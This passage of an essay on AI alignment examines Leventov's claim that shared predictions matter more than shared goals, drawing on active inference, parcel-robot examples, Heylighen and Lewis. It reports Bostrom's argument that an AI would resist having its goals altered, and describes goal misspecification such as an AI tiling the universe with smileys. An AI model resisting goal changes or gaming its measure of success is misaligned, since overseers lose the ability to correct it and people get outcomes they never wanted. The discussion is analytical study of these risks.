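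Now suppose that one robot also starts with a preferred probability of delivery of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. In standard active inference models, observations don't revise these preferences, so they stay the same after the same 1,000 attempts. The robots now have almost the same beliefs about the bridge, but one prefers to deliver its parcels and the other prefers to lose them. Agents that learned their preferences by counting outcomes would come to share them if they saw the same events, but they would prefer whatever happened most often.

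The *desire-as-belief thesis* holds that a rational agent wants things exactly as much as it believes them to be good. If that were true, ethical reasoning might do for preferences what evidence does for beliefs. Many philosophers think Lewis showed that the thesis contradicts Bayesian decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) objects that his proof relies on a condition inconsistent with the version of the thesis he used. Even without that condition, the paper refutes every form of the thesis that has only two levels of goodness. The formal question is therefore more open than it once seemed, but Leventov would still need an argument that desires follow moral beliefs, and that an AI's desires would do so too.

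An AI that already had other goals might also resist changing them. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent anyone from altering them. He mentions some exceptions, including an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. If that agent shared our methods of ethical deliberation, it might come to share our goals, but only because it already wanted deliberation or compassion to guide it.

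The proposal also assumes there is a single human model for the AI to match. Heylighen observes that people disagree about whether drugs, junk food and abortion are harmful, so even the instruction to avoid harm means different things to different people. An AI that perfectly matched one person's model could therefore be badly misaligned with another person's.

### What a goal in words leaves open

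Leventov's third premise is more plausible. A goal stated in words depends on the concepts and theories the listener uses to interpret it, so two agents can agree on the words but little else. Heylighen retells a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about an AI whose task is to maximise human happiness. The AI notices that happy people smile, uses smiling faces as its measure of success, and fills the universe with tiny smileys. Critics replied that a superintelligence would hardly make such a crude mistake. If it understood the task and did this anyway, the fault would be in what it cared about. A less intelligent system, however, could simply misunderstand the task.

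Adding more detail to the instruction helps only up to a point. Heylighen argues that most of our values are implicit, so we can't list them. Even with a list of 24 criteria for buying a product, a shopper would have to decide how to score its elegance, how to weigh safety against sustainability, and whether to simply add the scores. A person who shares our background settles such matters without being told.

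The same thing can happen with a parcel. Suppose the company and the robot both give "delivered" a preferred probability of 0.9, but the robot counts a parcel as delivered once the porter has it. As before, the robot gives the plan of driving to Ana's old building a risk of 0.044, but the company would give it a risk of 2.303. They disagree about where to drive even though they give "delivered" the same preferred probability.

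One could object that their goals were never the same, which is true if "goal" means a represented goal, because the outcome encoded in the robot already includes its own idea of delivery. Leventov's point is therefore strongest against trying to align an AI by stating its goal in a sentence. It also partly applies to represented goals, because a robot with the right goal can still fail if it makes a false prediction about the porter.

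"Futile" is too strong, though. People with very different views of ethics and science run businesses and hospitals together, and a parcel robot can serve Ana well without a theory of happiness. Agreement on a goal is most likely to break down when the goal is abstract or the agent can create situations that nobody considered when wording the goal.

### Judging frameworks by their use

Leventov wanted alignment to start from a robust theory of intelligent agents in which epistemology, rationality, logic and ethics fit together, but no such theory exists yet. Elsewhere, he argues that any mathematical theory simple enough to compute with will miss some human values. He recommends that researchers develop perhaps five to seven existing theories side by side, so that each covers some of what the others miss.

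He has since gone further and said that no framework for describing agents, including active inference, is foundational. He would judge them all as engineering tools, by how well they help people coordinate with AI systems, control them, align them and understand what happens inside them. This changes what it means to call predictions more important than goals, because a framework could be excellent for planning a robot's route and poor for negotiating with its owner. Beyond such differences in usefulness, there would be no fact about which framework was right.

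By this standard, predictive models are valuable partly because they make goals precise. Leventov's example is the goal of founding a colony on Mars. We need scientific and economic models to start to estimate its chances of success and its cost. He also observes that families, businesses and diplomats have always settled their differences by talking about goals, beliefs and intentions, and he wants an engineering theory of how they do it, based on predictive models. Such a theory would help the two robots at the charger. Each can already predict what the other will do, but to strike a bargain they also need to know what each would accept in exchange for giving way.
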